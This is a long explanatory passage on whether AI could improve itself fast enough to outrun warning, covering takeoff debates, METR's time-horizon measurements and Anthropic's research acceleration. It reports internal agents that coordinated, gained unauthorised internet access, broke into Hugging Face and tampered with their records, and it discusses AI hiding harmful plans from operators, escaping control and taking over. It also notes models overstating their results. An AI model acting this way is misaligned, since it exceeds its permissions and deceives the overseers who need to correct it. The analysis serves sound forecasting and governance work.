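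Eth and Davidson think companies could shorten the generations. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger system. They expect training time to delay a software explosion rather than prevent it. The delay could matter a great deal to people trying to follow what is happening, because each training run that takes weeks gives them that much time to study the previous system.

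### When AI improves the chips too

If computing power is the bottleneck, AI could also help produce more of it. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops, which they expect AI to automate in the order below. Each percentage is the chance that progress accelerates once that loop and any earlier ones are running, assuming regulation and other human obstacles don't interfere.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
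|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training methods and data | About 3 months to train a model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | The design and quality of chips | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make a stock of chips | About 75% |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build factories | About 90% |

The slowest loop, in which robots build chip factories and more robots, is also the most likely to accelerate. Better software requires new ideas, while these robots only have to copy what already exists. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, and more than that if the robots also improve. Chip technology has a good record too, as each doubling of research has yielded about five doublings of computing power per dollar.

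Evidence against a software explosion makes a sudden intelligence explosion less likely, but it isn't evidence against every kind. People outside the AI companies would have far more chance to foresee an acceleration that needed new chip factories, because these take years to build, are hard to hide and depend on suppliers in several countries.

Money already forms another loop. Better models bring in more revenue or investment, which the companies spend on chips and data. But people can interrupt this loop. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

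### Data, and the limits of prediction

More computing power doesn't help if a system has nothing useful left to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of these gains come only once. A company that has filtered the junk out of its training text can't get the same benefit by filtering it again.

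AI may be able to make other kinds of data, such as the tasks and simulated environments that models practise on. Language models have already done this with games, in the *GameSmith* experiment. Creating practice tasks for legal work or nursing is harder, because it requires knowing how real clients and patients would respond.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) argues more generally that thinking alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Bostrom had proposed that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort spent improving it, divided by *recalcitrance*, the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall shows that if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is at most linear.

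He then asks how recalcitrant prediction is, since nearly every intelligent task depends on it. He uses Bayes' rule, which states how a reasoner should revise the probability of a hypothesis when new data arrive. On this view, a system can become better at prediction in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, but not better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
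- It can start with better *prior* beliefs, the ones it holds before seeing any data. But it can't improve these intelligently without data, because it has no other grounds for preferring one to another.
- It can get better data, which usually means interacting with the world.

Benthall concludes that a system would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and that how hard these are to get depends on its surroundings. He says the argument isn't decisive.

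The limits on accuracy and speed are real, but the argument doesn't show that AI systems are close to them. The computing power needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, not counting improvements in the chips. The point about priors applies less to a series of reasoners than to a single one. A researcher who tries a hundred designs and keeps the one that learns fastest gives the next system a better starting point. This takes data, as Benthall would say, but an AI company can generate it by running experiments.

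His argument is strongest where data have to come from outside, as in the drug trials that Silver and Sutton mention. Self-improvement could therefore be fast in some kinds of work and slow in others.

### Growth spurts

Even within AI research, uneven progress could make an acceleration temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect what they call *growth spurts*, which happen when AI is good at improving only some of the algorithms that training requires.

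Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only the second. The first time it doubles the efficiency of that stage, training as a whole becomes 33% more efficient. The next doubling adds 20%, the one after that 11%, and then 6%. Training can never become more than twice as efficient as it was at the start, because the cost of the first stage doesn't change.

Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If a program uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where verifying results takes few resources, as when AI makes a trained model run faster, and smaller gains in the design of new kinds of model, where verification takes more.

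A spurt of this kind could make an AI much cheaper to run but leave it just as poor at planning a wedding or handling an unusual legal case. Observers who extended the trend would wrongly expect its other abilities to follow soon. They could also mistake the end of one spurt for a permanent slowdown, even though another spurt would begin if AI learned to improve the stage that was limiting progress.

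### Narrow acceleration

An acceleration could also last but stay narrow. The loop requires only that AI get better at improving algorithms, so it would continue even if the AI got no better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help with research on algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Their condition for accelerating algorithms includes only narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if algorithmic progress kept improving them at roughly its earlier rate, which may not happen if they depend on data the loop can't supply.

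Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also argues that automating AI research isn't enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. A loop that selects for benchmark scores could produce systems that excel at benchmarks without being superintelligent.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it in software, games, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, with slow progress in messier fields. An AI's success in games would then be a poor guide to its other abilities, because games are among the first things it would master. Narayanan's speed limit could hold for law firms and hospitals even while AI research advanced rapidly.

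Such an AI could still be dangerous, since skill with software is enough to do a lot of damage. Its other abilities might also catch up quickly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system, while pursuing higher benchmark scores, might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while people use them. Cotra thinks similar abilities would make AI reliable at many jobs at about the same time. An AI that had seemed useful only for research could then learn other work quickly, which would have been hard to predict from its earlier performance at that work.

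## Whether weaker systems would give warning first

Even very fast progress might be foreseeable if each powerful system resembled a slightly weaker one that people had already studied. But the weaker system might not give warning if a small increase in capability caused an abrupt change in behaviour, just as a bridge that holds nine lorries can collapse under a tenth. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 over whether AI has such a threshold.

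### A slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, makes the best-known case for gradual change. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so someone usually builds it first. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would also be nearly as useful, so it would have large effects too. Superhuman AI would then arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed, and people would have had time to test near-human systems and persuade governments to act. Christiano thinks the history of technology strongly supports this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

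He also proposed a test that counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

History mostly fits this pattern. AI Impacts, a research group, checked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The only exceptions it found were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that far back are very rough.

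Even a slow takeoff might give less warning than the test suggests. Suppose the economy grows by 3% in the first year, then by 10%, 25% and 45%. Output doubles over the four years, so the takeoff would count as slow if a one-year doubling came next. But the first year looks ordinary, and almost nine-tenths of the increase comes in the last two years.

Gradual progress can also be fast. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep, when introducing a model by Tom Davidson. Davidson predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

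Christiano no longer expects much time before superintelligence. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview from November, he put the chance of it arriving within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. World output shows no sign of doubling in four years. If superintelligence came that soon and quickly doubled the economy, the takeoff would probably count as fast by his own test. That would be consistent with his earlier view, since in 2022 he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

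### Many small innovations

Robin Hanson had defended gradual change ten years before Christiano, in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky that was later published as a book. Hanson expected AI to develop as industry did, through many people's inventions over decades or centuries, with each invention making later ones possible. Yudkowsky expected the decisive stage to take between a few hours and a few years.

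Hanson bases his position on the view, as AI Impacts summarises it, that intelligence is mostly a large collection of tools, each useful for a limited range of tasks, so no single invention supplies much of it. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he added that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. Other recent successes, such as Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had combined many small contributions. He thought it quite unlikely that one team would find a new design powerful enough to leave everyone else behind.

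If Hanson is right, many groups will have similar systems, so outsiders can learn about one group's system by studying another's. Public models still look somewhat similar. GovAI cites a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. But outsiders can't include a company's unreleased systems in such a comparison. And if progress became ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

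### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky has cited AlphaGo Zero as an example of a sudden jump, but his main evidence comes from evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten, chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second led to mathematics, spaceships and nuclear weapons. Someone who had tracked only the number of neurons would have had no reason to expect the second increase to matter so much more.

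Human evolution had intermediate stages, but they were short by evolutionary standards. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about seven million years ago, which is 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same share of AI's history, counted from the 1950s, is about one year. The comparison illustrates how weaker AI systems could come first and still give people little time to respond. It is not a forecast, since there is no reason for the two histories to run at the same relative speed.

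Christiano considers this the best argument for a fast takeoff. He replies that evolution was not selecting for usefulness. A chimpanzee's survival depended very little on whether it could do science or design tools, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these could go unused for millions of years. AI developers look for anything that makes a system more useful. If a simple change would make a product ten times better, some company will probably make that change while the product is still weak.

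*Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides this reply into two claims. The first, which nobody can check by rerunning evolution, is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for the ability to build up culture all along. The second is that developers will continually pursue whatever makes AI more capable.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are useful evidence about the second. GPT-6 Astra did far better when its harness preserved its earlier reasoning, so anyone who changed the surrounding software could gain access to a large amount of unused ability. That looks like the situation Yudkowsky describes. But once the benchmark existed, several groups found such improvements within months, as Christiano would expect of developers with a strong incentive to look.

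Yudkowsky also disputes how much a weaker version could do. He says chimpanzees are nearly useless for advanced work because they lack generality. Building a nuclear plant requires mastering so many unfamiliar fields that evolution could never have trained an animal for each one separately. Humans managed it because brains selected for tasks like chipping hand axes turned out to be general enough for physics. He sees no reason to expect an AI with most of this generality to appear first and have a tenth of the effect.

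The game-playing agents of 2026 fit Christiano's view better. Lumine 2's progress in unfamiliar games shows that it can generalize partially and unreliably, as a weaker version of the full ability would, but doesn't show how long this partial stage will last.

### Nuclear reactors and research loops

In a written exchange in 2021, the two also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano argued that before any AI is great at improving itself, another will be mediocre at it, so AI research will speed up gradually. Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops don't behave this way, and gave the example of a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons triggers the next and a multiplication factor of 1.001 has very different results from a factor of 0.999. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons would become about 22 billion with a factor of 1.001 and about 45 with a factor of 0.999.

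The analogy with a nuclear chain reaction is weaker than it looks. A reaction with a factor below 1 dies out, whereas AI research keeps making progress at a declining rate when the return to research, r, is below 1. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, but the difference is small near that threshold. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month, ten doublings take about 12 months with r at 0.95 and about 9 months with r at 1.05. At least if r rose slowly, people who missed the moment it passed 1 would still have some time to notice that each doubling was arriving sooner than the last.

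Astral Codex Ten adds that the loop has, in a sense, already begun, since AI tools were helping programmers with AI research by 2022. Yudkowsky's view requires that AI first helps a little, then improves for a long stretch without helping any more, and then becomes superintelligent. That is possible, but it is a specific prediction that needs its own evidence.

### Smooth measurements and sudden abilities

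Even if some measure of AI improves smoothly, people may not know what each value of it means. In the comments on the exchange, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the early GPT models mostly continued an existing trend in *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, on one standard test. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could tell from the trend in advance at which score a model would become useful. Someone could have predicted GPT-3's perplexity accurately and still been astonished by what it could do.

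Yudkowsky thinks this makes the smooth trend nearly useless as a warning. In hindsight, people will be able to find a curve that led up to the dangerous system, but they will not have been able to tell from it beforehand where the danger would begin. Christiano thinks this objection has no substance unless Yudkowsky names something better to measure. Christiano is willing to predict jobs done, money earned or benchmark scores, and expects gradual progress in all of them.

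Both can be right. Revenue and benchmark scores help predict how capable a system will be in general, but may be little help in judging whether it has crossed the threshold for a particular danger. Even when scores rise predictably, it can be unclear when a system will gain a specific dangerous ability.

Regulation and deception could also hide gradual progress. Regulation can keep moderately powerful AI out of the economy. Yudkowsky has said that self-driving cars might still not be on general sale when AI destroys the world, because selling them requires government approval. Deception could hide progress because an AI that could conceal only 95% of a harmful plan would have reason to do nothing, since its operators would notice the rest, but it might act once it was confident of concealing the whole plan. Its ability to deceive could therefore improve gradually while its behaviour changed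 suddenly.

An AI might not hold back so consistently, and a weaker one might try too early and get caught. That would be the most useful kind of warning, but people would have to recognise it. A developer who trained the AI until the attempts stopped might only have taught it to hide them.

### A new kind of AI

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes describes a case in which nearly all of people's experience with AI would be with the wrong kind. He doesn't expect large language models ever to become superintelligent. He thinks someone will eventually discover a different kind of AI, more like the human brain, and estimates that getting it from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence will take about 0 to 30 person-years of research. The forecast *AI 2027* puts the equivalent work for language models at millions of person-years.

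His reason is that the brain seems to use a fairly simple method of learning. The instructions for building it fit into the human genome, and people have used the same basic design to learn farming, computer science and rocketry without anyone modifying it. A person operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves within hours. An AI with a comparable method would need no separate engineering for each job. With language models, that engineering takes time and produces a series of imperfect products, from which outsiders learn what to expect. The AI Byrnes describes would skip this stage. He expects nobody to deploy it, inside or outside a company, before it is powerful enough to take control.

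The process wouldn't need recursive self-improvement, because a small team could do all the work. If the work could be divided perfectly, ten people would finish 30 person-years of it in three years. If language models could do the same research, a workforce equivalent to 10,000 people would finish in about a day. Real research can't be divided perfectly, and Byrnes expects language models to be no more than helpful tools in it, but any help they gave would shorten the warning further.

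Byrnes argues that a method this powerful could exist without anyone having found it. He concedes that very profitable technologies are usually discovered soon after they become possible, but he gives some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases. He also points out that researchers have tried for decades to work out how the human cortex learns and have not succeeded, so at least one powerful method remains undiscovered.

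The brain is good evidence that such a method exists, but much weaker evidence for the figure of 0 to 30 person-years, which Byrnes presents as a guess. The first working version might be slow, unstable or hard to train, as early neural networks were, which would give people years to study it. Language models may also get there first. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that people would probably find out quite soon whether he was wrong about them, and they have since taken on a growing share of AI research.

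### Systems that outsiders have not seen

Suppose the length of task that a company's best internal AI can handle doubles every four months. If the company releases each version, the public sees tasks twice as long every four months. If it waits a year, the next release handles tasks eight times as long. If research then speeds up so that doubling takes two months, the public sees a 64-fold jump between yearly releases, even though progress inside the company was continuous throughout.

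AI companies have a reason to work this way because, according to GovAI, a company can put a better system to work on its own research almost immediately. Cotra expects companies to release enough products to keep investors interested, but not to spend much effort on, say, a reliable personal assistant, which would be far easier to build after rapid progress in AI research. Narayanan agrees that some executives have stated this strategy, but thinks the market has forced companies to put more work into products than they wanted to.

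Little is public about what particular unreleased systems can do. One of the clearest views of AI at work inside a company came from a failure in July 2026, when OpenAI ran about 1,200 internal agents on cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but according to GovAI, they coordinated through a makeshift message board and obtained internet access without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

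The incident gave the public a warning, and it was fairly mild compared with what GovAI fears from more capable agents. But it was hard to keep quiet because the agents had attacked another organisation. If they had broken only into OpenAI's own systems, outsiders would have depended on the company to notice the break-in and tell them.

### Would the warning come in time?

Narayanan hopes that small incidents like this will accumulate. In his conversation with Cotra, he says that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself, and that safety shouldn't depend on preventing this. If weak models spread first, defenders can build what he calls an "immune system" and strengthen it as the models improve. If a strict safeguard contains every weak model and then fails, the first escaped model that defenders face will be a strong one.

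Cotra replies that this makes two assumptions. The first is that defence can keep up with attack. If powerful AI systems share goals that conflict with ours, they may cooperate, and people couldn't count on some of them to restrain others. The second is that there will be a clear sign in time if the first assumption is wrong.

Cotra tests the second assumption by supposing an experiment shows that AI can talk randomly chosen high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hopes that earlier tests would have shown the ability approaching, so that governments could tighten controls on materials first. Cotra asks what should happen if the very first test finds it. He then accepts that some kind of pause could be justified, provided the evidence is compelling and open models aren't good enough to make a pause pointless. So his confidence in gradual warning depends partly on someone testing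 early enough.

Their expectations also differ because they are looking for different events. Narayanan predicts that AI will affect society gradually, over decades, whatever happens inside the companies, because cautious professions such as medicine and law take a long time to adopt it. Cotra is asking when the first catastrophic use could occur. Slow adoption would provide very little protection against that, since a criminal or a badly behaved AI doesn't have to wait for hospitals to change their procedures.

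Narayanan also argues for assuming continuity because, he says, policy is in a very bad place without it. People could demand expensive precautions against any danger, even aliens who could land tomorrow without warning. It is fair to ask for observable evidence, but his argument isn't a reason to think that AI will progress continuously, since some dangers might be difficult to make good policy for.

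Cotra and Narayanan came closest to agreement on transparency. Cotra imagined having complete access to AI companies' logs, staff surveys and productivity experiments, and finding that AI systems had started to lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. He also called such access a way to achieve continuity, because outsiders would see the intermediate steps that a company would otherwise take in private.

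### Reports, auditors and a speed limit

In September 2026, GovAI published a paper proposing ways to get that access. Alan Chan wrote it with more than 20 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They argue that the feedback loop between AI and AI research could overcome obstacles such as diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but think it shows a coherent route to an intelligence explosion. They fear that people would lose control of AI systems, or that one company or state would become too powerful for others to restrain.

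A calculation by Chan and his co-authors shows how little time there might be for a warning. It assumes that AI does all the research and that no shortage slows it down. The first doubling in software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The first three doublings take over ten months and the last six take less than seven. If a company reported once a year, its first report would cover fewer than four doublings, and the next would appear months after the ninth. Even with quarterly reports, nearly four doublings would fall between the last two reports. Chan and his co-authors warn that the historical estimates they use may be too high.

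Under the proposal, AI companies would report standard figures to governments and independent auditors. Some would help predict an acceleration, such as how spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Others would help detect one, including the share of research contributions that AI makes and the pace of improvement in algorithms. Companies would also report how they supervise internal systems and what has gone wrong with them. Existing rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but coverage is uneven.

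Reports like these would mostly improve foresight about a system's capabilities. They would provide less information about how it will behave, apart from incidents the company had already noticed. Auditors inside the company could see more. Governments could require outside experts to test a system before the company uses it internally, or station them there permanently. The paper compares permanent placement with the inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. An auditor stationed at an AI company could observe how staff use an unreleased system without waiting for the next report.

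The most restrictive proposal is a limit on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, which GovAI calls a speed limit. Narayanan uses the same term for a limit he thinks the world already imposes, but the proposed one would be a rule. It would keep the steps between systems small enough for people to study each system before the next arrived. It would be the hardest proposal to write, because a regulator would need an agreed measure of capability. If Yudkowsky is right about smooth trends, a system could stay within the limit on that measure and still cross a dangerous threshold.

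Chan and his co-authors also raise the objections that a government could use a badly designed rule to slow down every company except a favoured one, and that slower progress would delay medical treatments and other benefits. Narayanan argued in 2025 that governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they restricted people's freedom in order to prevent speculative risks whose probability nobody could state. He pointed to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that provoked a strong backlash even though he considered it relatively weak. His objection applies much more to a speed limit than to reporting, which he supports.

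Slowing down could also fail because of theft. Christiano told Patel that if a company built a very powerful system and delayed deploying it for safety, there would be a good chance of someone stealing the system or the techniques behind it. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect what they already have. He also doubts that current risk assessment and governance are mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong, so auditors might have the right evidence and still misread it.

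All of these measures depend on regulators knowing which companies to watch. Chan and his co-authors would apply the strictest ones to companies at the frontier of automated AI research, or above some threshold of ability. Byrnes thinks training the new kind of AI he describes might take only one consumer graphics card, and that tens of thousands of people and groups could do it once the method was known. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says that knowing where all the giant data centres are and what code they run would help governments only marginally.

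## How fast AI is improving, and how much of the work AI does

Researchers can investigate whether AI progress has begun to speed itself up by comparing successive models on the same tasks, or by examining how staff work inside an AI company. METR, which tests AI models, published results from both approaches in November 2026.

### Time horizons

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's results. It has roughly this form:

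p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b were 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

The curve smooths over a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

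In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, it estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or a little over threefold a year.

A 27-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people do. It is also unrelated to the 27 hours that the Gemini team spent on one attempt at Minecraft.

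METR's method has been weakest on long tasks, because METR has had few of them. *How to game the METR plot* objects that people drew sweeping conclusions about AI's future from just 14 tasks. As an example of how much the fitted curve matters, it notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed almost 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours and none of those that take two to four, and the curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the task collection to measure well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks, so the switch in tasks may explain some of the change since 2025.

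The tasks are also more self-contained than most work, and software can usually score the results. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours, but someone who already knew the project would need less time. Work that passes automatic tests may still be unusable. In March 2026, METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

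METR's November tests included work that takes judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The 3.6-month doubling time applies to tasks with checkable answers, and nobody has a comparable trend for other tasks.

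### Whether the pace has changed

The self-improvement argument depends on the doubling time getting shorter, as it did between METR's two estimates. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for the same speedup in four measures of capability. Three of them, including the time horizon, had risen faster than they would have on a single steady trend since 2023.

Two separate trends fitted the data best, one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started ahead and improved two to three times as fast. This acceleration is real, but people could have caused it by inventing a better way to train models, and a feedback loop would produce much the same chart. Telling the two causes apart requires information from inside the companies.

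### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

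Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

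Across all developers, METR gets only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that Anthropic's public models alone fit a different pattern, with one jump when Claude Mythos arrived and no other change of pace. The scores of its internal models don't fit that pattern.

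METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. METR took no payment for the work. It disclosed that a member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. The public scores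 support an acceleration between almost nothing and threefold. Readers have to trust METR's judgment for anything more precise, and for the claim that AI is the main cause.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from its findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

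In April 2026 Anthropic described the acceleration as well short of a doubling. On 10 November, four days after Cotra's post, it stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Given METR's range, the true figure for current models could easily be above or below two.

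The policy also has an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed it, though METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. If they had, the public found out almost four months later, enough time at the doubled pace for more than seven months of progress at the old pace.

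### Lines of code

Anthropic's own figures look much more dramatic than METR's. According to an October securities filing that Infobae reported, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The filing also said that the daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

An engineer with 45 times as much code does not have 45 times as many research results. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out how the two are related, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. He started from an earlier figure, that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose that coding used to take a share s of a researcher's time, that code output has grown by a factor M, and that the researcher's thinking, writing and experiments have not sped up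 at all. A standard economic model then gives

growth in the researcher's total output = M^s

If s is one half, eight times the code means about 2.8 times the output.

This result depends little on whether code can substitute for the rest of the job, and stays between about 2.7 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions. If code can't substitute, researchers will move time to other work as coding gets easier, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code in the time that remains. The hours they move raise their output elsewhere. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of the day on it, and a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain the eightfold increase.

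It depends much more on what the extra code is worth.

| Assumption about the code | Growth in a researcher's output |
|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 2.8 times |
| AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
| The same, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function | 1.8 to 2.1 times |

Kwa takes the figure of 1.83 from a trial in early 2025 and calls it sketchy. He also notes that people are tempted to use AI to write things they would never have written by hand. For instance, METR's staff built a program that diagrams all the dependencies between a project's tasks, which is pleasant to have but adds little to the research. His best guess for the effect of coding agents alone is a factor of about 2.5.

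The later 45-fold figure would give 6.7 by the same formula, well above the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March. The newest lines are therefore probably worth much less on average than the old ones.

Research speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because they still have to share the company's chips. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research grows with the 0.55 power of labour and the 0.45 power of computing power. With the same computing power, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research only about 1.8 times as fast, and they would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double its speed. If labour's exponent were a third, in line with the estimated share of salaries in development costs, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would make research only 1.4 times as fast.

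The 1.8 from Greenblatt's formula happens to match the part of METR's estimate that AI would account for. This is mildly reassuring, because Kwa worked from code and METR mostly from other data. But several numbers behind both figures are guesses, and the figures would not have matched if those guesses had been slightly different.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure research directly. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind these figures, which is a reason for caution because Hong found in Epoch AI's tests that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

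Even an accurate estimate of Claude's share of the work wouldn't measure how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if Claude's share includes many tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, or if people spend a lot of time checking the results. Still, the share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, which is very fast. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the research by mid-2027.

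Epoch AI has proposed a more detailed measure, which divides the research of a leading AI company into over sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments, but outsiders can dispute them one task at a time, which they can't do with a single percentage.

Workers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up, so their estimates are no substitute for measurement. In an early 2025 trial, METR gave experienced programmers a set of tasks and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). METR believes programmers gain more from today's tools, but it could not measure how much when it tried to repeat the trial. Many programmers no longer wanted to do any tasks without AI, and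 some ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how long each task had taken.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

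### Research that agents could not do alone

Coding agents can speed up research even when they can't do it alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The models in the main test had never seen the paper on this method, so Epoch could check whether they were inventing a method or recalling one.

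GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew about the method, so we can't tell from their results whether they could have invented it.

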